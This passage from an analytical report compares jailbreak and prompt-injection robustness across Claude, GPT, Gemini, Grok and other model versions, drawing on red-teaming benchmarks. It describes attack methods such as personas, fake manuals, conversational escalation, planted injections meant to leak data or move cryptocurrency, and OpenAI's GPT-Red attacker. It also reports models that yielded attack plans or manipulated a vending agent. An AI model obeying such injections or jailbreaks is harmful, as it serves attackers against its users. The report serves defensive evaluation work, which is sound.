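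The reversal may also be due more to the automated scorer than to the judges. When one judge is enough to confirm a jailbreak, nearly every reply the scorer flagged counts. Franco used a different scorer for Fable 5.1's search attacks, and at least four judges confirmed 94% of the replies it flagged, compared with 54% of those flagged for Opus 4.8. The older scorer seems to have flagged many more borderline replies, which would make Opus 4.8 look worse under a lenient rule.

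The result is clearer when more judges must agree that a reply is harmful. Requiring all five judges to agree, instead of four, cuts the rate for Opus 4.8 by a factor of four but only halves the rate for Fable 5.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four judges each rated between 58% and 67% harmful, so the five-judge result depends largely on Gemini's ratings. About half of Fable 5.1's confirmed jailbreaks still met this requirement, so they weren't mostly marginal cases.

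Judging rules can have much larger effects than this. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attacks on three open-weight models in three ways. Attacks written in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program searched the replies for certain keywords, and 2.7% of the time when a language model judged the replies. Changing the judge between two versions of a test could therefore easily obscure any difference between two versions of a model.

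### The attacker changed as well

The comparison of Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 is the cleanest, because Franco tested both in the same round. Fable 5.1 was tested some months later against a newer attacker, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B. Nobody has re-run Fable 5 against the newer attacker, so part of the apparent regression may be due to a better attacker.

Franco gives three reasons to think that the difference between attackers doesn't fully explain the results. The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. A stronger attacker also shouldn't make the target safer, but child safety improved under search. Finally, a stronger attacker should help about equally with both methods, but the increase was much larger for persuasion.

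The last argument is the weakest. An attacker can revise a poor first draft during search but not in one-shot persuasion, so better writing could raise its success much more in persuasion than in search. The benefit of a better attacker also varies by target. In Anthropic's coding test, the stronger version of Shade raised the attack success rate 34-fold against Opus 5 and ninefold against Fable 5.

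Gray Swan had trained Shade specifically for that job, though, while the two Qwen models are both general-purpose and differ mainly in age. This change alone seems unlikely to have made persuasion 18 times as successful. But it is quite plausible that the new attacker is about two and a half times as good at persuasion, which would be enough to explain the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5, but not that it is less robust than Opus 4.8.

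### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's own tests point in the same direction and don't have the problem of a changed attacker. The Fable 5.1 card reports how often each model responded harmlessly to harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Most of these requests did not include a jailbreak. Through the programming interface with no standing instructions, 96.94% of Fable 5's responses and 94.67% of Fable 5.1's were harmless, so the failure rate rose by a factor of 1.7, from 3.1% to 5.3%. On Anthropic's website, with its standing instructions, the shares of harmless responses were nearly equal, at 99.54% and 99.53%.

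Anthropic ran these tests without its production classifiers, so a change in the classifiers can't explain the drop. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall relative to Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail, for example by declining to name a dose but describing how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders are deliberately strict about such answers, many of which discouraged drug use.

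Franco noticed a similar pattern in a sample of Fable 5.1's replies to persuasion attempts. About a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks began like a refusal or a lesson and then supplied what the attacker wanted. In one, the model called the request emotional abuse and then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognise.

Anthropic's reviewers also found that the new model was somewhat more susceptible to framings that could make a harmful request seem legitimate. For instance, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. One-shot persuasion exploits this kind of weakness, so both sources point to the same likely mechanism as well as the same direction of change. They report changes of different sizes, but they measured different things.

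Anthropic found no improvement on child safety. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of long conversations and Fable 5 in 88%, with margins of error of five or six points. This is compatible with Franco's combined result, in which the gain under search and the loss under persuasion cancelled each other out.

Attacks on Gray Swan's injection benchmark succeeded about a sixth as often against Fable 5.1 as against its predecessor. Fable 5.1 was therefore more resistant to injection but less resistant to persuasion. An overall robustness score for the two versions would depend mostly on how much weight each weakness got.

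Results differed for other Claude releases. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the share of harmless responses rose from 97.27% for Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1, which cut failures by more than half. Anthropic described Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on such requests. The size of the change in version number did not predict whether results improved or worsened. Franco's ranking is already out of date, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

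### OpenAI's GPT-5 line

The longest series of tests on OpenAI models uses a single kind of attack. Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), both of the security company Adversa AI, tried it on ten models in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*. They made 154 to 175 attempts per model, using five harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the replies.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Requests broken at least once |
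|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.9% | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.2% | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 3 of 5 |

GPT-5 mini and the "pro" variants of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also had a rate of zero. For a buyer moving from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the result would have depended on whether they used the standard or pro tier.

The standard versions alternate between zero and a small positive rate, but the counts are too small to be good evidence of regressions and recoveries. The 1.7% for GPT-5.4 comes from three successes. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were equally vulnerable, all three would have occurred on GPT-5.4 by chance about one time in eight.

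If GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were equally vulnerable, all seven successful attempts would have been against GPT-5.1 less than 1% of the time, counting each attempt separately. However, the attempts repeat the same five requests, so they aren't independent. Counting by request instead, GPT-5.1 failed on three and GPT-5 on none, which would happen about one time in twelve if the models were equally vulnerable.

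Polyakov and Kuznetsov divide the models into robust and fragile ones and call the resistance of the robust group absolute, but their margins of error don't support this. A model with no successful jailbreaks in 175 attempts could still have a true jailbreak rate of up to about 2.2%, higher than the rate measured for GPT-5.4.

The success rate also depends heavily on the requests used. On 20 other harmful requests, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 24% of the time, compared with 1.7% in the comparison of ten models. The researchers had also developed the attack on GPT-5.4, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. The drop from roughly 15% for the GPT-4 models is much more convincing than any of the changes between GPT-5 versions.

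### Other repeated tests

The best repeated test of Google's models covers Gemma, its family of small open-weight models, rather than the Gemini models in its products. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used a program that repeatedly altered its most successful attacks while keeping a varied collection of them. Mitra ran it from scratch three times against each of four generations. The share of attacks in the final collection that worked was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4.

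All three runs against Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With three runs per model, two equally vulnerable models would still separate this completely one time in ten, and Mitra does not claim statistical significance. Plain harmful requests, sent without any attack, also worked most often on Gemma 3, which makes the regression more believable. An earlier version of the paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. The rates were then two to three times as high, but the models were in the same order.

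As with the Claude models, the categories most vulnerable to jailbreaks changed between versions. The jailbreak success rate on cybercrime requests fell from 83% for Gemma 3 to 2% for Gemma 4, while the rate on misinformation requests fell only from 80% to 53%. These category figures are rough, since a larger judge model labelled as harmful only 34 of 46 replies that the original judge had labelled harmful.

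Mitra also replayed each generation's attacks on the others, and the results show how a static test can hide a regression. Of the attacks developed against Gemma 2, 19.0% worked on Gemma 2, but no more than 6.7% of the attacks from any other generation worked on Gemma 3. A tester who replayed the Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would therefore have reported a large improvement, even though fresh attacks worked on Gemma 3 much more often. Gemini 3 Pro's result in the re-run after Gray Swan's second contest has the same weakness.

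Alibaba's small Qwen models became less resistant to jailbreaks and then more resistant across successive versions. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the share of safe responses under attack was 79.0% for Qwen-7B, 35.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.6% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's share was only 52.0% with thinking switched on, so whether it came close to Qwen-7B's level depends on that setting. Variants of a single DeepSeek version can also differ widely. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks worked 9.6% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% of the time on the variant DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

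The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts universal jailbreaks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found none in Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or the newer Claude and GPT models. Both the Claude and GPT lines were stable by this measure, although a 75% threshold would miss every difference that Franco found.

*JailMeter* (2026), which covers 11 attacks on four of Meta's Llama models and eight GPT models, provides the main evidence for steady progress. Attacks succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was clearest within each family. These results are evidence against the idea that robustness varies randomly from version to version. However, a general decline in success rates can still include increases between some versions, especially for one kind of attack or one subject.

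Successive versions of a benchmark don't always repeat the same test. The industry group MLCommons measures how much jailbreaks raise the rate of unsafe responses. The average increase for text models was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of its benchmark and 7.57 in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). MLCommons warns against reading this drop as progress, since it changed the models, requests, attacks and judges between the two versions.

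### Gains since 2023

Over a longer period, the improvement in some models is much larger than these ups and downs. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Averaged over the attacks, the success rate was 59.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and 16.8% for its o1-mini, from 2024. It was 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. (The text of the paper puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 17%, but the table gives the higher figure.)

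Release date alone doesn't explain the gain. DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (2025) had average rates of 61.6% and 61.8%, no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Xu and colleagues chose one or two models from most developers, so their results show progress across the field better than changes within any one model line.

The gain also varied widely by attack. One attack that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 95% of the time never worked on o1-mini, while another's success rate fell only from 83% to 68.5%. Requests written in cipher succeeded more often on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (42.5%) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (9.5%), possibly because GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to follow the cipher. *JailMeter* similarly reports that small models sometimes resist complicated jailbreaks only because they can't carry out the instructions. A more capable successor can lose this accidental protection even if its safety training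 is better.

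## Rankings of rival developers by outside testers

To find out whether rival developers keep their order in robustness, testers have to attack several developers' models in the same way, ideally over more than one generation. A nonprofit, several security companies and two government bodies have published tests of rival developers' models since late 2025. The security companies sell protection against the attacks they measure, so they benefit when every model looks easy to break. That gives readers more reason to doubt the high success rates these companies report than the order in which they rank the models.

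### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, released a ranking of four flagship models in July 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while attacks costing under $300 broke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The harmful requests in the test covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

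The testers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, such as giving the model a persona or asking it to fill the gaps in an invented technical manual. Most came from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. Each attack is a template that can hold any harmful request.

FAR.AI tested the attacks in three rounds to save money. It first tried each one on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of these moved on to 24 new requests, and those that met the same threshold again moved on to the full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

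| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

FAR.AI calculated the costs for Gemini and Grok by dividing what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figures imply that it spent about $5,000 on Gemini and $3,700 on Grok, so most of the difference in cost per jailbreak comes from the number of jailbreaks.

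A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore also estimates the cost for an attacker who tries candidate attacks in random order. This attacker screens each candidate on eight requests, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total to make sure that they work reliably. The expected cost is

*c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V* / *W*) × *R*.

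*c* is the average price of one attempt, and *s* is the share of candidates that pass the screen, so the square brackets contain the average number of attempts per candidate. *V* is the number of candidates and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so *V*/*W* is how many candidates the attacker goes through before finding one that works. *R* corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the working attacks are all different, and larger if many are variants of one idea.

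Suppose an attempt costs two cents and 10% of candidates pass the screen. Each candidate then takes an average of 17.5 attempts, which cost 35 cents. If 50 of the 1,000 candidates would pass both tests, the attacker goes through 20 candidates on average and spends $7. If the 50 are similar enough that *R* is 2, the estimate doubles to $14.

By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The exception is biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The claim that Gemini was jailbroken for under $300 is therefore true only of the simple average. An attacker who skips the screen would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under all the settings the testers used.

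The order of the domains varies more between the two methods. Cyber is the cheapest domain in which to attack Grok by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive by the second method, at $206. This may be because many of the working cyber attacks are near-duplicates or only just reach the 75% threshold.

The announcement also overstates one result by describing $58 as enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and neither random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

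### What the price leaves out

The $14,000 figure depends more on the size of the test than on the models. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, then with 95% confidence the true share of working attacks is no more than about three in a thousand. FAR.AI's figure is the cost of searching at that rate. A test with 10,000 attacks and no success would have given a higher figure for the same models. The technical report gives the same bound, $14,200, for all four models wherever it found no working attack, so the figure can't be used to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

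FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which require more resources because the attacker has to search against each model. According to the technical report, these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was not the hardest possible test. An adaptive test might well separate the models that tied for the top rank.

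The formula also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and it has no term for accounts that a developer bans. Because it includes the price of an attempt, a developer that halved its prices would halve the cost of jailbreaking its model without changing the safeguards. A comparison of two versions therefore needs the number of jailbreaks as well as the dollar cost.

FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that the automated graders had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. At that rate, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The graders did confirm ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so they probably miss fewer of the clearest cases. Still, the lack of biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks.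 The lack of any for Claude and GPT is stronger evidence because it extends to cyber, where the graders missed only 11%.

Other testers have found that no major developer's models are immune. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each gave the auditors a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the power grid in under 12 hours. The auditors randomly assigned each product one of the two scenarios and replaced the product names with letters, so readers can't use the results to rank the products. The results are compatible with FAR.AI's, because an attacker can get one harmful plan without a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of all requests.

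### One prompt or a conversation

In May 2026, Cisco, which sells network and security products, compared 15 closed models from five developers in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also attacked it in conversations, where an attacker can rephrase a refused request, split it into harmless-looking steps or escalate gradually. They tested the models without extra filters or standing instructions, whereas FAR.AI tested models with whatever safeguards their developers apply to outside customers.

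The table gives attack success rates for six of the models. Where it gives a range, the bounds follow from the study's highest and lowest rates and from the changes between the two tests.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% (lowest of 15) | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 2% to 34% | 56% to 88% |
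| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 8% to 43% | 7.89% (lowest of 15) |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 43% to 65% | 8% to 30% |

On single prompts, Opus 4.5 ranks first of the six models, GPT-5.4 is close behind and Nova Lite is last. In conversations, Nova 2 Lite ranks first, followed by Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Nova Lite, though Nova Lite's exact place among those three is uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok are at the bottom. A buyer choosing between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite would have picked Gemini 3 Pro based only on the single-prompt test, but Nova Lite based only on the conversation test.

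Some of the reordering could be due to chance. Each model faced about 466 conversational attacks, so the gap between Nova 2 Lite and Opus 4.5 is within the margin of error. On single prompts, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 differ by 11 successful attacks out of 2,006. But in conversations, GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Opus 4.5, a difference far too large to be due to chance. So models that look equally good on single prompts can differ a lot against a persistent attacker.

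The two tests used different attacks, so the fall in Nova Lite's rate doesn't mean that longer conversations make it safer. The kind of conversational attack also matters. For every strategy Conley and Chang tried, such as role play, the most and least robust models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its attack success rate in conversations by 45 percentage points, nearly as much as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

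Conley and Chang call their work a snapshot and warn that the rankings could change if they repeated it. But it includes a few older models and their successors. Nova 2 Lite did better than the original Nova Lite in both tests, so Amazon's low ranking on single prompts was partly due to an old model.

### Injection rankings

Developers rank in a different order again for injection. *LivePI* (2026) gave agents a real virtual machine with email, chat, files, code repositories and a cryptocurrency wallet, all under the testers' control. The testers planted malicious instructions in seven kinds of input to make the agents do things such as leak protected information, weaken security settings or send cryptocurrency.

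Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists overall attack success rates. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest, at 10.7%, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 at 16.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (27.2%), GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai (27.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.6%) were close together, with the highest rates. Kimi K2.5's second place is surprising because its predecessor, Kimi K2, did much worse than OpenAI's models in Gray Swan's second contest. However, GPT-5.3-Codex is a programming variant, so the two results don't show that Moonshot overtook OpenAI's main models.

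*LivePI* also tested a defence that filters prompts and checks each action before the agent carries it out. The defence stopped every attack that had succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex without it, so the model's third place would matter little to a customer with such a defence.

PromptArmor, another security company, published a larger ranking, *FrontierBreach*, in November 2026. It covers 22 models doing long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. A program adapts attacks that the company has found in real products and plants them in these tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.4%, and Grok 4.5 had the highest, at 91.4%.

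FrontierBreach is a single round of testing, but PromptArmor included older and newer models from most developers, so we can compare two generations against the same attacks.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2, 10.0% |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 22.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.4% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 50.0% |
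| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 7.6% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max, 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max, 30.5% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, 38.6% | Muse Wonder, 15.2% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, 39.0% | GLM-5.3, 37.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 91.4% | Grok 4.7, 33.3% |

Anthropic leads among the older models, and Google and OpenAI overtake it among the newer ones. Of the 28 pairs of developers, 19 keep their order and nine swap, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.36. Five of the nine swaps are due to Moonshot, whose Kimi model falls from third place to last. Without Moonshot, tau rises to 0.62.

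These numbers probably understate how well the order lasts. Five of the older models have rates between 31% and 39%, and PromptArmor gives each a margin of error of nearly seven points, so their order is unreliable. All the rates in the ranking are multiples of 1/210, which suggests that each model was tested on either 210 separate cases or 42 cases with five runs each. If there were only 42 cases, the true margins would be wider than the published ones, because runs of the same case tend to have the same outcome.

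Several of the pairs aren't true successors either. Fable 5.2 belongs to a different line from Opus 5, and OpenAI sells Sol and Astra side by side in its GPT-6.2 generation, so some of OpenAI's improvement may come from a change of tier. The clearest successors are the Qwen, GLM, Grok and Kimi models. Qwen and GLM barely changed, Kimi got worse, and Grok improved, with Grok 4.7 having about a third of Grok 4.5's attack success rate. The Grok and Kimi changes both came with small steps in version number.

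Google's position has changed the most across the published injection tests. It ranked last in Gray Swan's second contest and in LivePI, but by September it ranked highest among Claude's rivals in Anthropic's results, and in November it took the top two places in FrontierBreach. The tests differ, and Gray Swan's contest used an outdated Google model, but a move from last to first is hard to attribute to method alone.

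Anthropic's rank has been steadier, but it no longer always leads. Fable 5.2's rate of 10.0% is clearly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's, while its gap to GPT-6 Astra is within the margin of error. This ranking is particularly useful as a check on the long series in Anthropic's system cards, because neither Anthropic nor Gray Swan published it.

### Good at one, poor at the other

For a few models, both kinds of test covered the same version. When the versions differ, a difference in results could come from the kind of attack or from changes in the model.

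| Model | Jailbreaks | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak (FAR.AI) | 2.8% within 15 attempts (Gray Swan, July) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak (FAR.AI) | 20.0% on the same test; 33.3% in FrontierBreach |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 (FAR.AI) | Last of five in LivePI |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 (FAR.AI) | Last of 22 in FrontierBreach |
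| Claude Opus 4.5 | First of 15 on single prompts (Cisco) | First of 13 in Gray Swan's second contest |
| Nova 2 Lite | First of 15 in conversations (Cisco) | In the weaker group in the same contest |

GPT-5.6 Sol shows the clearest mismatch between tests. It tied with Fable 5 in FAR.AI's test, but on Gray Swan's July benchmark, prompt injections succeeded against it seven times as often as against Fable 5 and ten times as often as against Opus 5. Anthropic published that comparison, but PromptArmor also found GPT-5.6 Sol weaker than Opus 5, failing 3.3 times as often. FAR.AI's result is therefore a poor guide to how secure these models are as agents.

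The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different defences. FAR.AI's requests concern weapons and cyberattacks, the subjects for which Anthropic and OpenAI have built the most filters, and those filters wouldn't be expected to stop most injections. Nova 2 Lite's results show a similar mismatch, but filters can't explain it because Cisco tested the model without added filters.

xAI seems at first to be another example. Grok 4 was close to the GPT models when Gray Swan replayed its contest attacks, while Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's jailbreak test. But Grok 4.5 was also the easiest model to inject in FrontierBreach, so the difference is at least partly between versions of Grok and not between the two weaknesses. The table as a whole suggests that the two kinds of robustness are related, since two models do well on both and two do badly on both. Six models chosen because somebody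 happened to test them twice are too few to say how strong the relationship is.

### Rankings that include more than one generation

LivePI, Cisco's study and the American auditors' test each covered models at one point in time, so none can show by itself whether a ranking lasts. FAR.AI's test comes closer because, two weeks before the final round, its staff ran the same attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, as well as on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude and GPT had no universal jailbreaks in either generation. Grok 4.5 had no universal biology jailbreaks, whereas the expert had found ten for Grok 4.3. In every other domain, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and it had more overall in the random search.

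The gap between the top two developers and xAI therefore persisted through one version change. This result is modest because the models came out only months apart, Google had no new version to test, and Fable 5 is not the direct successor of Opus 4.8.

Cisco's results strengthen the case somewhat because Cisco tested earlier versions with a different method. In conversations, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were far more robust than Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. FAR.AI found the same division among their successors. Which of Google and xAI ranks last is less certain, since Grok's result in Cisco's study depends heavily on the reasoning setting.

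FAR.AI promised to add new models as developers release them. On November 11, its announcement still contained only the July results, and all four developers have since replaced the models it covers.

The UK AI Security Institute has tracked jailbreaks for longer, and measures how much time its experts need to find a universal one. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The underlying data are in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Davies, a researcher at the institute, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours, six months apart, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

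The hours an expert needs to break a model reflect a real attacker's effort better than a success rate does, but they depend on the expert's skill. If the institute's staff became more skilled in those six months, the newer models improved more than 40-fold. The time also varies by subject. Davies reports five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so a developer can be far ahead on one subject without being ahead on the rest.

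The institute's experts broke every system they tested, and the government notes that protection still varies between companies. The time figures compare model generations rather than developers, so they show how quickly a ranking could change but not whether developers kept their places. A 40-fold gain is eight times the difference in price between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's test. Hours and dollars aren't directly comparable, but a developer near the bottom could plausibly catch up within a generation if it invested in safeguards.

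A new version of a model is not guaranteed to be more robust than the last. Davies attributes the gains in robustness to engineering work rather than to more capable models, and found only a weak link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). In May 2026, FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026). Low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged, so at least one weakness had persisted because the developer hadn't fixed it.

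Two newer projects could eventually provide a proper series. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, so a model can't win by refusing everything. One of its five tests checks whether refusals survive common jailbreaking techniques. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers off, but it means the classifiers account for part of the gap between closed and open models. The index was launched with a list of risks developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft and supported by security companies including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Gray Swan. The index has only one set of results so far.

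The other project is Gray Swan's tracker. Gray Swan's staff run each new release on private benchmarks, including chemical and biological jailbreak tests that already cover 54 models. In the news report *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) describes what appears to be this tracker as independent and notes that open-weight models did worst. Gray Swan's business ties to the developers it ranks limit that independence. In the tracker's November results, attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, against 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI was still ahead of Google on this kind of jailbreak four months and a full model generation after FAR.AI's test, although Google had by then overtaken it on injection in FrontierBreach.

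## How training and safeguards change robustness between versions

A Google model came last in Gray Swan's second injection contest, published in March 2026, and a newer one came first in PromptArmor's injection test that November. But OpenAI stayed ahead of Google on jailbreaks. Whether such rankings last depends on how developers train models against new attacks between releases and change the filters and monitors around them. OpenAI has described its training in some detail, and some of its claims can be checked against outside tests of the same models.

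### An attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built only to attack other models. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which two sides improve by competing. GPT-Red attacked, and a varied group of other language models defended. Each practice scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as an email's text, a banner on a web page or a tool's output, and what counted as a successful attack.

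GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure. A defender earned a reward only if it resisted the attack and completed its original task, so refusing everything earned nothing. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red's old attacks stopped earning rewards, and it had to find stronger and more varied attacks. After this training, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections that GPT-Red generated. The company keeps GPT-Red in-house, where attackers can't use it.

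To test GPT-Red in unfamiliar settings, OpenAI built a copy of the arena from Gray Swan's second contest. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each made, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it made more. But GPT-5.1 had been in the leading group in the contest, so doing well against people evidently gives little protection against a trained attacker. OpenAI compared only GPT models, so it is also unknown whether Claude would keep its lead over GPT-5.1 against GPT-Red.

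GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI had trained every production model since GPT-5.3 against weaker predecessors of GPT-Red, an automated attacker. By the end of its own training, GPT-Red could still break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. Training against the weaker predecessors had therefore not protected these models from GPT-Red.

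GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. One type of attack, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Successive products differ in much besides GPT-Red, so to isolate its effect, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without GPT-Red's attacks and publish both results.

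OpenAI reports that the training didn't reduce the model's general capabilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, but gives no figures for either. The training used an amount of computing power comparable to some of the company's biggest post-training runs (the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text).

GPT-5.5 scored worse than GPT-5.4-thinking on OpenAI's own test of attacks through connectors, although both came after OpenAI had started training with automated attackers. OpenAI's claim that each GPT release in this period was more robust than the last therefore isn't true of every test, though it may be true of GPT-Red's attacks.

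### OpenAI's own injection scores

OpenAI now also uses GPT-Red's attacks as a test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the first indirect-injection results, which OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 card in August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) extends these results and adds one from Gray Swan's benchmark. The table's middle column shows the share of individual attacks that succeeded, and the last column shows the share that succeeded within 15 attempts.

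| Model | OpenAI's test, per attack | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% in July, 27.0% in September |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% in July |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% in July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% in September |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% (second-hand) | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% (second-hand) | – |

Astra's resistance to direct injection was 99.99%, so that test can show almost no further improvement. OpenAI has already dropped its connector test for this reason.

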